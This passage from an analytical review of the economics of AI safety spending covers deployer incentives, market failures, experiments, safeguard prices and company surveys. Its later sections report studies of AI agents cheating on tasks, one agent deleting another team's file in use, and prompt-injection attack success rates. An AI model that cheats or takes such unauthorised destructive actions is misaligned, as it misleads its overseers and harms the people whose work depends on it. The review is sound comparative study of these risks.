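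The cost curve matters more. In Tsoy's model, the deployer pays the same price for every unit of data, and each unit helps less as the total grows. The deployer therefore makes up for any shortfall by the provider even without a law, so a legal minimum below the deployer's target gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to the deployer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue grows steadily with safety, while each further improvement costs the deployer more than the last. The deployer therefore adds a fixed amount of safety and makes up for the provider's shortfall only when the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues expect their proof to extend from squared costs to higher powers, but that extension would not cover a constant price per unit.

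Bargaining has an effect in the same direction. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after its safety training, so deployers pay a lower fee if it leaves more work to them. In the other model, the parties agree on the split before anyone invests, so the provider keeps its percentage however little it does.

Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies. The most useful evidence would show whether deployers cut their own safety work when their provider releases a safer model. The answer probably depends on the safety measure. A retailer may well drop its filter for abusive language once the model stops producing any, as Tsoy's formula predicts, but it has to test how the model handles its refund rules either way.

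### Deployers that expose each other

Deployers may also depend on one another directly. A retailer and a delivery company might let their agents share customer records, so that a leak at either firm exposes both. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study this kind of problem using the example of airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but not those that arrive on transfer from other airlines.

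In their example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing itself a loss of $1,000 and a 10% chance of passing such a loss to the other firm. Protection costs $185 and removes both risks at their source. A firm's expected costs are then:

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $185 | $285 |
| Firm does not | $200 | $280 |

If the other firm protects itself, protection saves $200 and is worth buying. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only $180, which is less than it costs. The saving is smaller because the other firm's failure causes the loss anyway in one case out of ten, and a second disaster does no further damage. Both firms protecting themselves is a stable outcome, and so is neither doing so, but the second costs each firm $95 more.

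How quickly the incentive weakens as the group grows depends on how harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so with ten airlines, protection is still worth $181 to an airline when none of the other nine has it. But one infected computer can infect every other machine on its network, so with the same probabilities, protection is worth $77 with ten firms and about $1 with 50. Agents that share a database look more like the computers, since one corrupted entry can reach all of them.

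A small intervention can be enough, because each firm wants to protect itself if the others do. In the two-firm example, a fine of just over $5 on a firm for not protecting itself would make protection the better choice whatever the other firm did, so neither would end up paying it. A binding commitment by one firm to protect itself would also be enough. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ from one another and gives conditions for "tipping", in which a change by some firms leads the others to follow.

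The relationship between provider and deployer in Tsoy's model is the opposite, because one party's safety work replaces the other's. Anderson and Moore describe a model by the economist Hal Varian that allows for both kinds of dependence. When safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does the work and the others free-ride. Reporting flaws in a shared model may work this way, with one large bank finding and reporting them and small deployers benefiting without contributing. When safety depends on the weakest member, the party with the least to gain sets the level for all, and adding members makes the system less reliable.

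### Safety that buyers cannot see

Tsoy's provider can charge more for a safer model only because deployers know how safe it is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what happens when only sellers know the quality of their goods. Suppose the quality of used cars varies evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, which is worth at most 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody pays p. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

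Anderson and Moore point out that the same reasoning applies to software. Buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors don't invest in it. In the example of the five retailers, the provider would do no safety work beyond the baseline if nobody could see it. Retailers that expected this would add 19 batches each. Their customers would be as safe as before, but the industry would spend $76,000 on safety data instead of $49,900.

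Hidden quality does more harm between deployers and their customers, because customers can't add the missing safety themselves. If customers can't tell a careful retailer from a careless one, accidents hurt the careless retailer's reputation less, so it sets a lower safety target. The careful retailer may increase trust in shopping agents generally, but Akerlof notes that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group.

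Publishing test scores helps only if the scores measure the right thing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user study that simulates a market for high- and low-quality AI systems and varies what users learn about them. Some of the low-quality systems are as accurate as the good ones in external testing, so users could not identify them from an accuracy score alone. The study covers quality in general, not safety, but a model can likewise score well on a public safety test and still leak a retailer's customer records.

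The lemons argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. *The Market for Silver Bullets* rejects this assumption for security products because the seller lacks information too, and Anderson and Moore concede that vendors often don't know how secure their software is. If so, forcing providers to disclose what they know would achieve little, and a certificate would be only as reliable as the testing behind it. When many deployers share a model, all of them would benefit from the test results, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for the tests.

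## Experiments on safety decisions and tests of what safeguards cost

The models of Gordon and Loeb, Tsoy and others assume that decision-makers compare the cost of safety with the losses it prevents. Two experiments from 2026 come close to testing this, although one used paid participants recruited online and the other used AI models. The costs are easier to find out, from price lists and from tests of the models that deployers buy.

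### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step and earned 0.6 to 1 points, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned 2 to 2.4 points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

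Unsafe choices were risky for whoever won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race, the expected points per player are:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
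|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, so the temptation to play unsafe is large at every level of risk. If both players always play unsafe, they end up far worse off at 60% and 90% risk, but slightly better off at 10%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that participants would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. The difference between 60% and 90% was 0.03 standard deviations, although with 241 participants in those two groups, a true difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation remains possible. The researchers added the 10% group later, and there unsafe play was more common than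 in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the regressions and the test statistics agree on the direction.)

This pattern doesn't fit the theory of the game very well. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, constant unsafe play is an equilibrium at 10% and 60% risk. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Behaviour should therefore have changed between 60% and 90%, but it changed between 10% and 60%. Participants may simply have noticed that they stood to lose little by racing at 10% and a lot at the higher risks. If managers reacted the same way, raising a company's risk from low to substantial would change its decisions, but raising it further would have little effect.

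### What the rival did

The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. For participants who had just played safe themselves, this predictor had a coefficient of 0.61 or 0.64, depending on the version, so their odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. A participant in this group who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after such a move.

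The size of the effect is uncertain. The preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own base rate of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057), an odds ratio of 1.3, which would raise the 50% to 57%. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either figure as a causal effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048). This result is not significant without a control for the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

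The rules of the game also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to play unsafe. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments without that risk. If the rival always plays unsafe and the maximum risk is 90%, a player who also plays unsafe in all nine rounds can expect 7 points. One who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards is certain to lose the race but keeps 16.6 points. A real company that falls behind is still liable for the harm it causes, unless it is too poor to pay.

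Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. It also didn't model harm to outsiders. Participants saw their rival's last choice, whereas a retailer can see that a competitor has launched an agent but rarely knows how much the competitor tested it first. If companies do imitate each other's caution, they probably have to guess how cautious their competitors were from launch dates.

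### When an inspection is worth its cost

The race offered no way to learn about the risk before taking it. Deployers can usually test first, and *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) examines whether AI models choose to do so. In one scenario, a model plays a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage assistant. It can launch at once or inspect a validation report first. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing.

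Let p be the probability that the system has a problem and c the cost of inspecting. Assume that an inspection finds every problem, that the company then cancels, and that every undiscovered problem causes a failure. The expected results are:

- launch without inspecting: 100(1 − p) − 150p
- inspect first: 100(1 − p) − c

The difference is 150p − c, so the inspection is worth buying if 150p exceeds c. The probability must be above 6.7% if the inspection costs 10 points, 20% if it costs 30, and 40% if it costs 60.

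A company that bears only 40% of the damage from a failure would lose 60 points instead of 150, so it should inspect only if 60p exceeds c. If an inspection costs 30 points, the company's threshold rises from 20% to 50%, and if it costs 60 points, the company never inspects. Being able to repair the problem lowers the threshold. If a company bears the full loss but can fix a problem for 50 points and then launch, an inspection is worth 200p, and the threshold for a 60-point inspection falls from 40% to 30%.

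### What the AI models chose

Tafveez tested four models, all of which now have successors, on 900 scenarios in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. The scenarios varied the probability of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and the form of the evidence. A follow-up experiment used 50 selected scenarios to separate the effect of cost from the effect of a duty to fix what an inspection finds. The first two columns below come from the follow-up and the last two from the main experiment.

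| Model | Inspects if free | Inspects at a cost of 60 | Inspects at p = 10% | Inspects at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | near 100% | near 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 60% | 81% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% | 53% |

The drop at 60 points isn't a mistake in itself, since the rule recommends giving up that many points only when a problem is fairly likely. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had previously skipped the inspection in them, so the percentages don't generalize to other decisions.

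Some models responded to probability much less than the rule requires. The main experiment used costs of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. Someone who followed the rule would inspect at two of these four costs when p is 10% and at all four when p is 70%, so their inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. The rates of GPT-5.5, Sonnet and o3 rose by only 13 to 21 percentage points, even though nearly all the explanations the models gave for their choices compared costs with benefits.

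But the rule assumes that every undiscovered problem causes a failure, and many of the problems in the scenarios were mild. In a quarter of the scenarios, the worst an inspection could find was a documentation error that affected no one. In another quarter, it was a small loss of quality in 2% of unusual cases. If an undiscovered problem causes a failure with probability f, cancelling is better than launching only when f is above 40%, and the inspection is then worth p(250f − 100). When f is lower, the inspection is worth nothing because the company would launch anyway. If f is zero for the two milder levels of severity and one for the two more serious levels, probability matters in only half the scenarios, and the predicted rise is about 25 points. By that standard, the three models responded a little too weakly to probability.

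Their response to severity fits this reading. The inspection rate of o3 rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the most serious, and most of the change across the models came between the second and third severity levels. Opus, the most cautious model, looks less sensible by the same standard because it inspected in 85% of the scenarios with negligible problems, where paying anything for an inspection wastes money.

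Tafveez also varied what happened after a problem came to light. When the inspection was free but any problem had to be fixed, with possible delay or cancellation, o3 inspected 40% of the time. When the duty to fix problems remained but delay and cancellation were not mentioned, it inspected 86% of the time. This has some logic too, because a forced cancellation over a harmless problem would lose 100 points. A company that stops a project for every finding, however small, may give its teams a similar reason not to test.

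These results apply directly to companies that let an agent decide when to run a check. Such a company would do better to make important checks compulsory, or at least not count them against the agent's budget. The results are much weaker evidence about managers, because neither experiment tested real deployers or security professionals spending a company's money. A more direct test of managers' decisions would give such professionals a fixed risk and a real budget, then vary their share of the loss or the deadline for the expense to pay off.

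### The price of a check while the system runs

In practice, the computing part of c can be read off a price list. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* gives prices per million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Suppose a retailer uses Gemini 4 Neon, a recent Google model, to check customers' requests. If each check involves reading 1,000 tokens and writing 20, a million checks cost:

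| Processing | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | $5.40 / $27.00 | $5,940 |
| Standard | $3.00 / $15.00 | $3,300 |
| Batch | $1.50 / $7.50 | $1,650 |

Even the cheapest option costs over a hundred times as much as the small language model that can do the job for $14. Google also bills reasoning as output, so a checker that reasons for 500 tokens before answering would cost $10,800 at the standard price.

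The table also shows that a batch check costs less than a third as much as a priority check. A filter has to work while the customer waits, but monitoring can run overnight in batches. Reviewing a 5% sample of a million requests this way would cost about $83. However, by the time the review finds a wrong answer, the customer has already received it.

False alarms are still likely to cost more than computing. At the $5 a call assumed earlier, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of a million legitimate requests leads to $50,000 worth of calls to human agents. If the extra reasoning reduced that rate to 0.8%, it would save $10,000 in calls for $7,500 in computing.

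Some safeguards come with the model, and the deployer can't remove them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with stricter protections against misuse for hacking. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), the company says these protections may constrain some legitimate security testing. That doesn't affect a retailer's refund agent, but a security firm may have to buy another model for part of its work. Google sells "Cyber Permissive" versions of some Gemini models, which, judging by the name, block less security work. They normally cost the same as the standard versions, but Google excluded them from a half-price promotion, so until the end of November a buyer of Gemini 4 Carbon paid twice as much for the permissive version.

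### Cheap instructions and false successes

A written instruction is one of the cheapest safeguards. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, tested whether instructions keep models from cheating, which means passing a task by illegitimate means instead of solving it. The study gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of cases when the instructions contained no warning. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5% of cases.

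A 200-token instruction costs very little. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models, as $2 per million input tokens. At that price, adding the instruction to a million requests would cost $400, or $20 with the discount for text that the provider has stored from earlier requests.

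The strictest instruction removed about three-quarters of the cheating at almost no cost. This fits Gordon and Loeb's assumption that the first dollars prevent the most harm, although it covers only one level of spending. Even with the instruction, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. Some of those increases may be chance, because with 23 tasks per model, one additional case raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points. A deployer would have to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

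Cheating also inflates the measured return on the agent itself. Without a warning, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Suppose a company's agent has the same rates, attempts 100,000 tasks a year, costs $150,000 and saves $5 for each task it really completes. If the company counted every pass as a completed task, it would calculate savings of $207,500 and an ROI of 38%. Its true savings would be $130,500, for an ROI of −13%.

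This can make a good safeguard appear to reduce useful output. If an instruction stopped all the cheating and changed nothing else, the pass rate would fall from 41.5% to 26.1%, and a manager who watched only that number would conclude that the safeguard had cut the agent's output by more than a third. The company would benefit from knowing that the lost passes came from cheating, so this is one case where it has a reason to pay for evaluation even if it bears none of the harm to others.

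### The price of an evaluation

Computing is a small part of an evaluation's cost when the questions are short. Tafveez's main experiment required 4,500 decisions from each model. If each decision used 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, repeating the experiment would cost about $126 on GPT-6.2 Astra, priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and about $32 on Sol.

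Testing costs much more when the errors are rare. If a test of n independent cases finds no error, the company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent errs in fewer than 1% of cases therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each case costs $2 in computing and $5 for a person to judge the result, the first test costs about $2,100 and the second about $21,000. A test for an error rate below 0.01% would cost about $210,000, nearly as much as the retailer's whole safety package.

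The value of the test depends on how many cases the agent will handle. For an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a year, an error rate of 0.1% means ten wrong refunds, and hardly any company would pay $21,000 to rule out a higher rate. At ten million refunds a year, the same rate means 10,000 errors, and the test costs about a fifth of a cent per refund. Large deployers can therefore afford much more precise tests than small ones, even when both use the same model.

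Attack tests have a different price structure because they depend on human ingenuity. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, runs public competitions in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, reports over $1 million in prizes across 19 competitions since September 2024. These competitions covered 147 models and produced 8.5 million conversations. The prize money comes to at least $53,000 per competition, $6,800 per model and 12 cents per conversation, before staff and computing costs.

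Few deployers would pay such sums to compare models before choosing one. They don't have to, as long as someone publishes the results.

### Choosing a model is a safety purchase

The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

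The rates differ widely. The table lists them with the providers' prices and the cost of 100,000 tasks at those prices, assuming each task uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $8.00 / $40.00 | $24,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | $2.00 / $10.00 | $6,000 |
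| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $3.00 / $15.00 | $9,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $1.50 / $7.50 | $4,500 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $0.75 / $3.75 | $2,250 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

Price is a poor guide to these differences, since Sol costs less than Neon and cheats less. Capability may be a poor guide too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's own capability tests. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat in those tests was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspect the training methods instead. A deployer that wants an honest agent has to look up or measure its cheating rate.

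The table shows how much a deployer would pay to avoid each case of cheating. If the rates held in its own work, moving from Hydrogen to Sol would cost $1,500 more per 100,000 tasks and prevent 17,500 cases, at about 9 cents each. Moving from Sol to Astra would cost another $18,000 and prevent only 300 more, at $60 each. The first move is worthwhile for nearly any company, but the second makes sense only if a case of cheating costs the company more than $60 or if it needs Astra's abilities anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects.

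A company that bears 40% of the harm would take the second step only if each case did at least $150 of damage in total. But avoiding the worst models costs 9 cents a case, so even a company that bears very little of the harm has a reason to do it. Companies under cost pressure may therefore be more likely to choose safer models than to adopt most other safety measures.

The rates in a deployer's own work will differ from those in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. If they were all a hundred times lower, moving from Hydrogen to Sol would cost about $9 per case avoided, and moving from Sol to Astra about $6,000. Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and reliably distinguishing a true rate of 4.1% from one of 0.8% would take roughly 350 independent runs per model. The difference between Sol and Astra is even smaller.

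List prices are also only a rough guide to costs, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. LeMagIT's *Gemini 3.8 Flash gagne en performance, mais coûtera 2 fois plus cher* (2026) notes that Flash uses more tokens than before and that its price will double in January 2027. At the new price, Flash will cost as much per token as Hydrogen, which cheats far less.

A model that rarely cheats may still be weak in other respects. Gray Swan separately tested how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results. The chance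 was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that companies can download and run themselves, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A retailer whose agent reads emails from strangers should give these figures more weight than one whose agent only sorts internal files.

Published scores like these address the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers won't pay for quality they can't see. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks, as Faisal points out, although it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

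The choice of model also changes how much other safeguards are worth. Suppose a filter catches half of all cheating. If the tracker's rates held, it would stop 31,400 cases per 100,000 tasks on Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 550 on GPT-6.2 Sol. If the filter cost $5,000, each case stopped would cost about 16 cents on Flash and $9 on Sol. A company that has switched to Sol may reasonably skip the filter. One that kept Flash to save $3,750 would need the filter and would still have far more cheating than on Sol.

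## What companies say they do and spend

Some safety measures, such as a simple filter or a model that rarely cheats, cost very little. Surveys are the main evidence on whether companies adopt such measures, and their results vary widely. Executives at large companies surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported having, on average, seven out of ten responsible-AI measures in place. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Home Office, 2026) found that only 24% of businesses using or considering AI had any practices for managing its security risks. Both figures may be accurate, because the surveys covered different companies and practices.

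### Pressure for returns

Companies' use of AI is growing faster than their profits from it. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among organisations using AI, the share doing so at scale had risen from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share of respondents crediting AI with any effect on operating profit had barely changed, at 37%. One in five said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of operating costs, including the price of tokens. Even so, 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the following year.

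The 37% figure reflects respondents' opinions rather than accounting data. More than a quarter of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs were midlevel managers or staff without management duties, who may not know what AI adds to their employer's profit.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a lower figure from a stricter question, with only 22% of respondents saying that the return on AI had met or exceeded their expectations. ISACA is a professional association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, and it also sells training. The other 78% aren't necessarily disappointed. In ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026), Keith Bloomfield DeWeese, a manager at the association, describes "enormous pressure on organizations to show that AI is paying off" but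 adds that most don't yet know whether it is.

In a survey published by the insurance broker Gallagher in February 2026, nearly two-thirds of organisations said they measure the return on AI, and they expected the gains to take 28 months on average to outweigh the upfront cost. 82% said that AI was already helping their revenue. Revenue isn't profit, but the gap between this figure and McKinsey's 37% suggests that the sample and the wording matter a great deal, and Gallagher's article doesn't give the number of respondents.

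A long payback period makes safety spending harder to defend. Suppose a retailer pays $1.4 million to install an agent that saves $50,000 a month, a payback period of 28 months. Safety measures that cost $10,000 a month would stretch it to 35 months. If the measures also prevent $12,000 a month in wrong refunds and claims, the true payback period is 27 months. But a manager who can't demonstrate the avoided losses has to present the 35-month figure.

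None of this shows that companies respond to return-on-investment pressure by cutting safety. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 28% of respondents' organisations spend more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI, but not how much of that spending goes to safety. They also don't report whether the organisations that limit AI use to save money have reduced testing or review.

The UK survey also included 44 in-depth interviews, which give more direct evidence of the trade-off, though only for ordinary computer security. An interviewee at a medium-sized transport or storage company wanted the firm to be a hard target for attackers, but warned against measures "which would make us less competitive". Another, at a wholesale or retail company, had pointed out that a new customer-management system didn't support multi-factor authentication (confirming a login by a second method), but the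 company bought the system anyway.

### Policies and what executives know

ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy in 2026, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*.

A policy is cheap to write, and a company that has one can't necessarily act on it. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026) reports that 56% of ISACA's respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. These respondents were auditors and security staff, who are more likely to know than most of their colleagues. Since 68% of organisations had at least a limited policy, at least 24% of respondents worked somewhere with a policy and didn't know how long a halt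 would take, assuming everyone answered both questions.

Companies' confidence that they understand AI's risks is also a poor guide to what they do about them. In Gallagher's survey, 93% of businesses said they understood these risks quite or very well, up from 77% in 2024, but fewer than half had adopted a risk management framework, assessed the ethical impact of their AI or written a plan for AI incidents.

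Between July and September 2025, EY surveyed 975 top executives with some responsibility for AI, all at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that only 12% of them matched the right controls to all five of the AI risks they were shown. The figure was 11% for chief risk officers and 6% for chief executives. EY decided which answers were correct, so some that it marked wrong may be defensible. In the same survey, 85% of the executives said that their companies were implementing continuous monitoring of AI agents. Executives who can't match controls to risks may also misjudge whether that monitoring works.

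### Which measures companies adopt first

DSIT and the Home Office surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025, which avoids the problem of self-selected respondents. The survey's weights make the results representative of all UK businesses with employees and some IT, most of which are very small.

The 24% with security practices for AI is a share of businesses using, adopting or considering it, and those only considering it had less reason to prepare. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, and another 10% were adopting or considering them. Even if every business with security practices for AI had already adopted it, they would make up only about 35% of adopters. A further 38% of those using, adopting or considering AI planned to introduce practices within a year, while 31% had no plans. In EY's survey, the share with no plans was below 2% for each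 measure.

The UK survey doesn't list AI safeguards one by one, but it does so for ordinary security, where companies face similar choices.

| Measure | All businesses | Businesses with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% | 93% |
| Password policy | 74% | 96% |
| Restricted administrator rights | 73% | 96% |
| Two-factor login | 47% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |
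| Risk assessment | 30% | 72% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 84% |
| Review of direct suppliers' security | 15% | 48% |

Cheap measures are the most common. The top three come with widely used software or need little attention once set up, whereas risk assessments, training and supplier reviews take up staff time repeatedly. Penetration testing, in which a company pays or assigns people to attack its own systems, stands at 13%. Two-factor login is an exception because it costs little to buy but adds a step to every login, much as an AI safety filter delays every answer. Visibility to customers doesn't explain the order, since they can't see a company's malware protection or its administrator rights.

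Large companies are only 1.3 times as likely as the average business to have a password policy, but more than four times as likely to train their staff. Fixed costs are a bigger burden for small companies, which probably explains part of the difference. Large companies also have more to protect against. In the past year, 69% noticed a breach or attack, compared with 43% of all businesses.

Many businesses leave security to their suppliers. Asked about buying software, 38% said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies, and another 12% didn't consider it at all. A retailer that chose its AI model this way would have little idea how much of the safety work it still had to do itself.

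*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking for AI itself, covering 2,972 mostly large companies around the world. Its AI Company Data Initiative used a language model to read annual reports, policies and web pages. The model recorded a measure only where a document explicitly mentioned it, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The companies could then correct or add to their entries.

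| Measure with public evidence | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment | 28% |
| Data-protection impact assessment | 18% |
| Policy on human oversight of AI | 12.4% |
| Controls against bias | 9% |
| Human-rights impact assessment | 7% |
| Register of the company's AI models | 2.7% |

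Companies report AI strategies and committees far more often than measures that act on the running system. Relying on disclosures favours this result, because a company naturally names its committees in its annual report but has little reason to describe its filters there. A company may therefore use a measure that it doesn't report. Disclosure can also change much faster than practice. Thomson Reuters reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing something about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

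Being easy to publicise doesn't seem to be enough to make a measure common. Companies could publicise human-rights assessments as easily as data-protection assessments, yet data-protection assessments are more than twice as common. European law has long required them for high-risk uses of personal data, which probably explains much of the difference.

The executives' answers and the public record differ most on outside checks. In EY's survey, 72% of technology, media and telecoms companies and 61% of other companies had independent assessments of their responsible-AI practices. In the public record, about 270 of the 2,972 companies mention controls against bias, and only about five of those (2%) cite a third-party audit. This gap casts some doubt on the executives' figures, because a company would want to publish a favourable audit. However, the two measures aren't the same, and a company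 may keep an audit private.

### The claim that responsible AI pays

Consulting firms often argue that safety measures raise the return on AI. If they are right, companies under pressure for returns should want more of these measures, and there would be less need for laws requiring them.

PwC (2025) writes that nearly 60% of executives say responsible AI boosts ROI and efficiency. It surveyed 310 US business leaders in September and October 2025, asking what they thought were the biggest benefits that organisations "can gain" from responsible AI and AI governance. Improved return on AI investment was the most common answer, at 58%. Respondents didn't need to have measured a return or to work for a company that had obtained one, so the figure is evidence of a widespread belief but is almost no help in estimating what a safety measure would earn.

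EY's evidence is better because it compares companies with and without particular measures. Executives whose companies had real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth from AI and 65% more likely to report cost savings. These figures compare how many executives reported an improvement, not how large it was. EY (2025) blurred the difference in a UK press release, which said that respondents with an oversight committee "reported 35% more revenue growth". A company that grows by 2.1% instead of 2% has improved its growth, but its growth is only 5% higher.

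An association of this size can arise even if monitoring does nothing for revenue. Suppose half of all companies use AI heavily and half lightly. Among heavy users, 90% have monitoring and 70% report better growth. Among light users, 50% have monitoring and 38% report better growth. Within each group, monitoring makes no difference at all. Across both groups together, though, 59% of the companies with monitoring report better growth, compared with 43% of those without it, so companies with monitoring are about 35% more likely to do so. (The example also matches EY's finding that 54% of all respondents reported better growth.)

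Tinkoff and colleagues identify a group of "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. These respondents report working to reduce more kinds of AI risk than others do. They are also 2.7 times as likely to be scaling AI agents other than coding agents, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. Nearly three-quarters have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Any of these last three differences could explain their profits, even if risk management contributed nothing. The group has only 92 members, so a percentage within it can easily be off by ten points.

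Companies that adopt one safety measure also tend to adopt others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one measure. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, 28.7% of the companies that report an impact assessment also report a policy on human oversight. The totals imply that about 6% of the other companies do. Company size is part of the reason, since 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion publish an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. EY surveyed only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but that range still covers companies with revenues of $2 billion and $200 billion.

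Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite research by the company Thomson Reuters in which organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see revenue growth from AI as those with an informal approach. This association is stronger than the one EY found between monitoring and revenue, even though a strategy document prevents no harm by itself. The surveys differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both results largely reflect how seriously a company takes AI in general.

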